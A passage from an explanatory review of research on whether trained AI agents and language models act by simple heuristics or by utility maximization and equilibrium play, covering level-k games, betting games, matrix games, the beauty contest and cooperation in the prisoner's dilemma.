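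*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the planning to the network's *kernels*, which are small calculations repeated at every square. Some of them extend a planned path. The network can therefore build a plan from simple local operations, but this doesn't show that a simple rule will predict its behavior.

### Which resources are scarce for a trained agent?

According to resource-rational analysis, people use heuristics because time and mental effort are scarce. This might imply that heuristics will stop describing AI agents as computing gets cheaper. If so, giving an agent more computing time should move it from simple rules toward maximizing utility.

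The Sokoban agent makes fewer greedy moves when given extra computation steps, and reasoning models choose between gambles almost exactly by expected value. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested four models in games where each level of reasoning, up to level 10, leads to a different move. People have reasoned to about level four at most in experiments. In one game, the correct moves for successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and so on, so a model can't get them all right by repeatedly subtracting 3. The models stayed accurate at all ten levels when the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned.

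They did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its earlier moves. Clear evidence about the opponent was scarce then, a problem people also have. Reasoning explicitly about the opponent's strategy helped, so more thinking can partly make up for the lack of evidence.

The agent in the coin experiment lacks evidence, not computing power. It has only seen coins at the right end, so it can't tell which goal its designers meant. Gigerenzer's argument for heuristics also starts from limited experience, but it concerns overfitting to a small sample. The CoinRun agent's training examples all fit two goals, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't help.

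Agents can also be limited by memory. GPT OSS 120B, the weakest language model in the rock-paper-scissors study, won less often as the game went on, possibly because it couldn't make use of a long history. Agents' ability to act randomly is limited too. When Foster gave Qwen3.8 exact probabilities to follow, reasoning doubled its average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. With both reasoning and the random-number tool, the error fell to 1.4 points.

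So the argument from scarce computation explains only some of the simple rules in trained agents. Agents with more computing power should rely less on rules that save computation, but the argument gives no reason to expect the same for rules that come from narrow training or from having no way to randomize.

### Do more capable agents come closer to maximizing?

In competitive games, more capable models earn more. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new betting games, so that models couldn't rely on remembered solutions, and ran more than 40,000 matches among 12 models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated score, at 0.72 chips per game above average, and LLaMA 3.3 70B had the lowest, at 2.56 below. Allowing more thinking raised earnings in all four model families tested, although the gain was statistically significant in only one. In 27 games for which the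 researchers calculated an equilibrium, the leading models played about evenly against the equilibrium strategy, while weaker ones lost to it.

A player can earn the equilibrium payoff against an equilibrium opponent without playing the equilibrium strategy. In Foster's game, a Row player who always chooses Top earns the full $18.75 against such an opponent. The betting games therefore show that capable models avoid costly mistakes, which is closer to maximizing than to equilibrium play.

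In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), Nie, Luo and colleagues tested a small language model with 9 billion parameters. It solved famous games perfectly, but on unnamed payoff tables with two options per player, the best of its four attempts came close to equilibrium only 34% of the time. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case payoff, came close 72% of the time. The model seems to have memorized the answers to the famous games. Training it on small tables raised its success on larger, unfamiliar ones from 2% to 61%.

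Playing closer to equilibrium can also mean earning less. In the *beauty contest*, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is 0, but people guess about 37 on average, so the best guess against them is about 25. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites a 2025 study in which leading models guessed around 18. That is closer to equilibrium than people's average guess, but below the best guess against them.

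*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents approach equilibrium in repeated games if they learn each other's strategies from play and eventually reply almost optimally. This suggests that the two predictions should converge under those conditions. Agents that predict only the next move can be expected to reach only the single-round equilibrium, which is mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

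Cooperation shows no common trend from older to newer models. Affonso found that among OpenAI's small models, it fell toward the equilibrium, from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose away from the equilibrium, from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.
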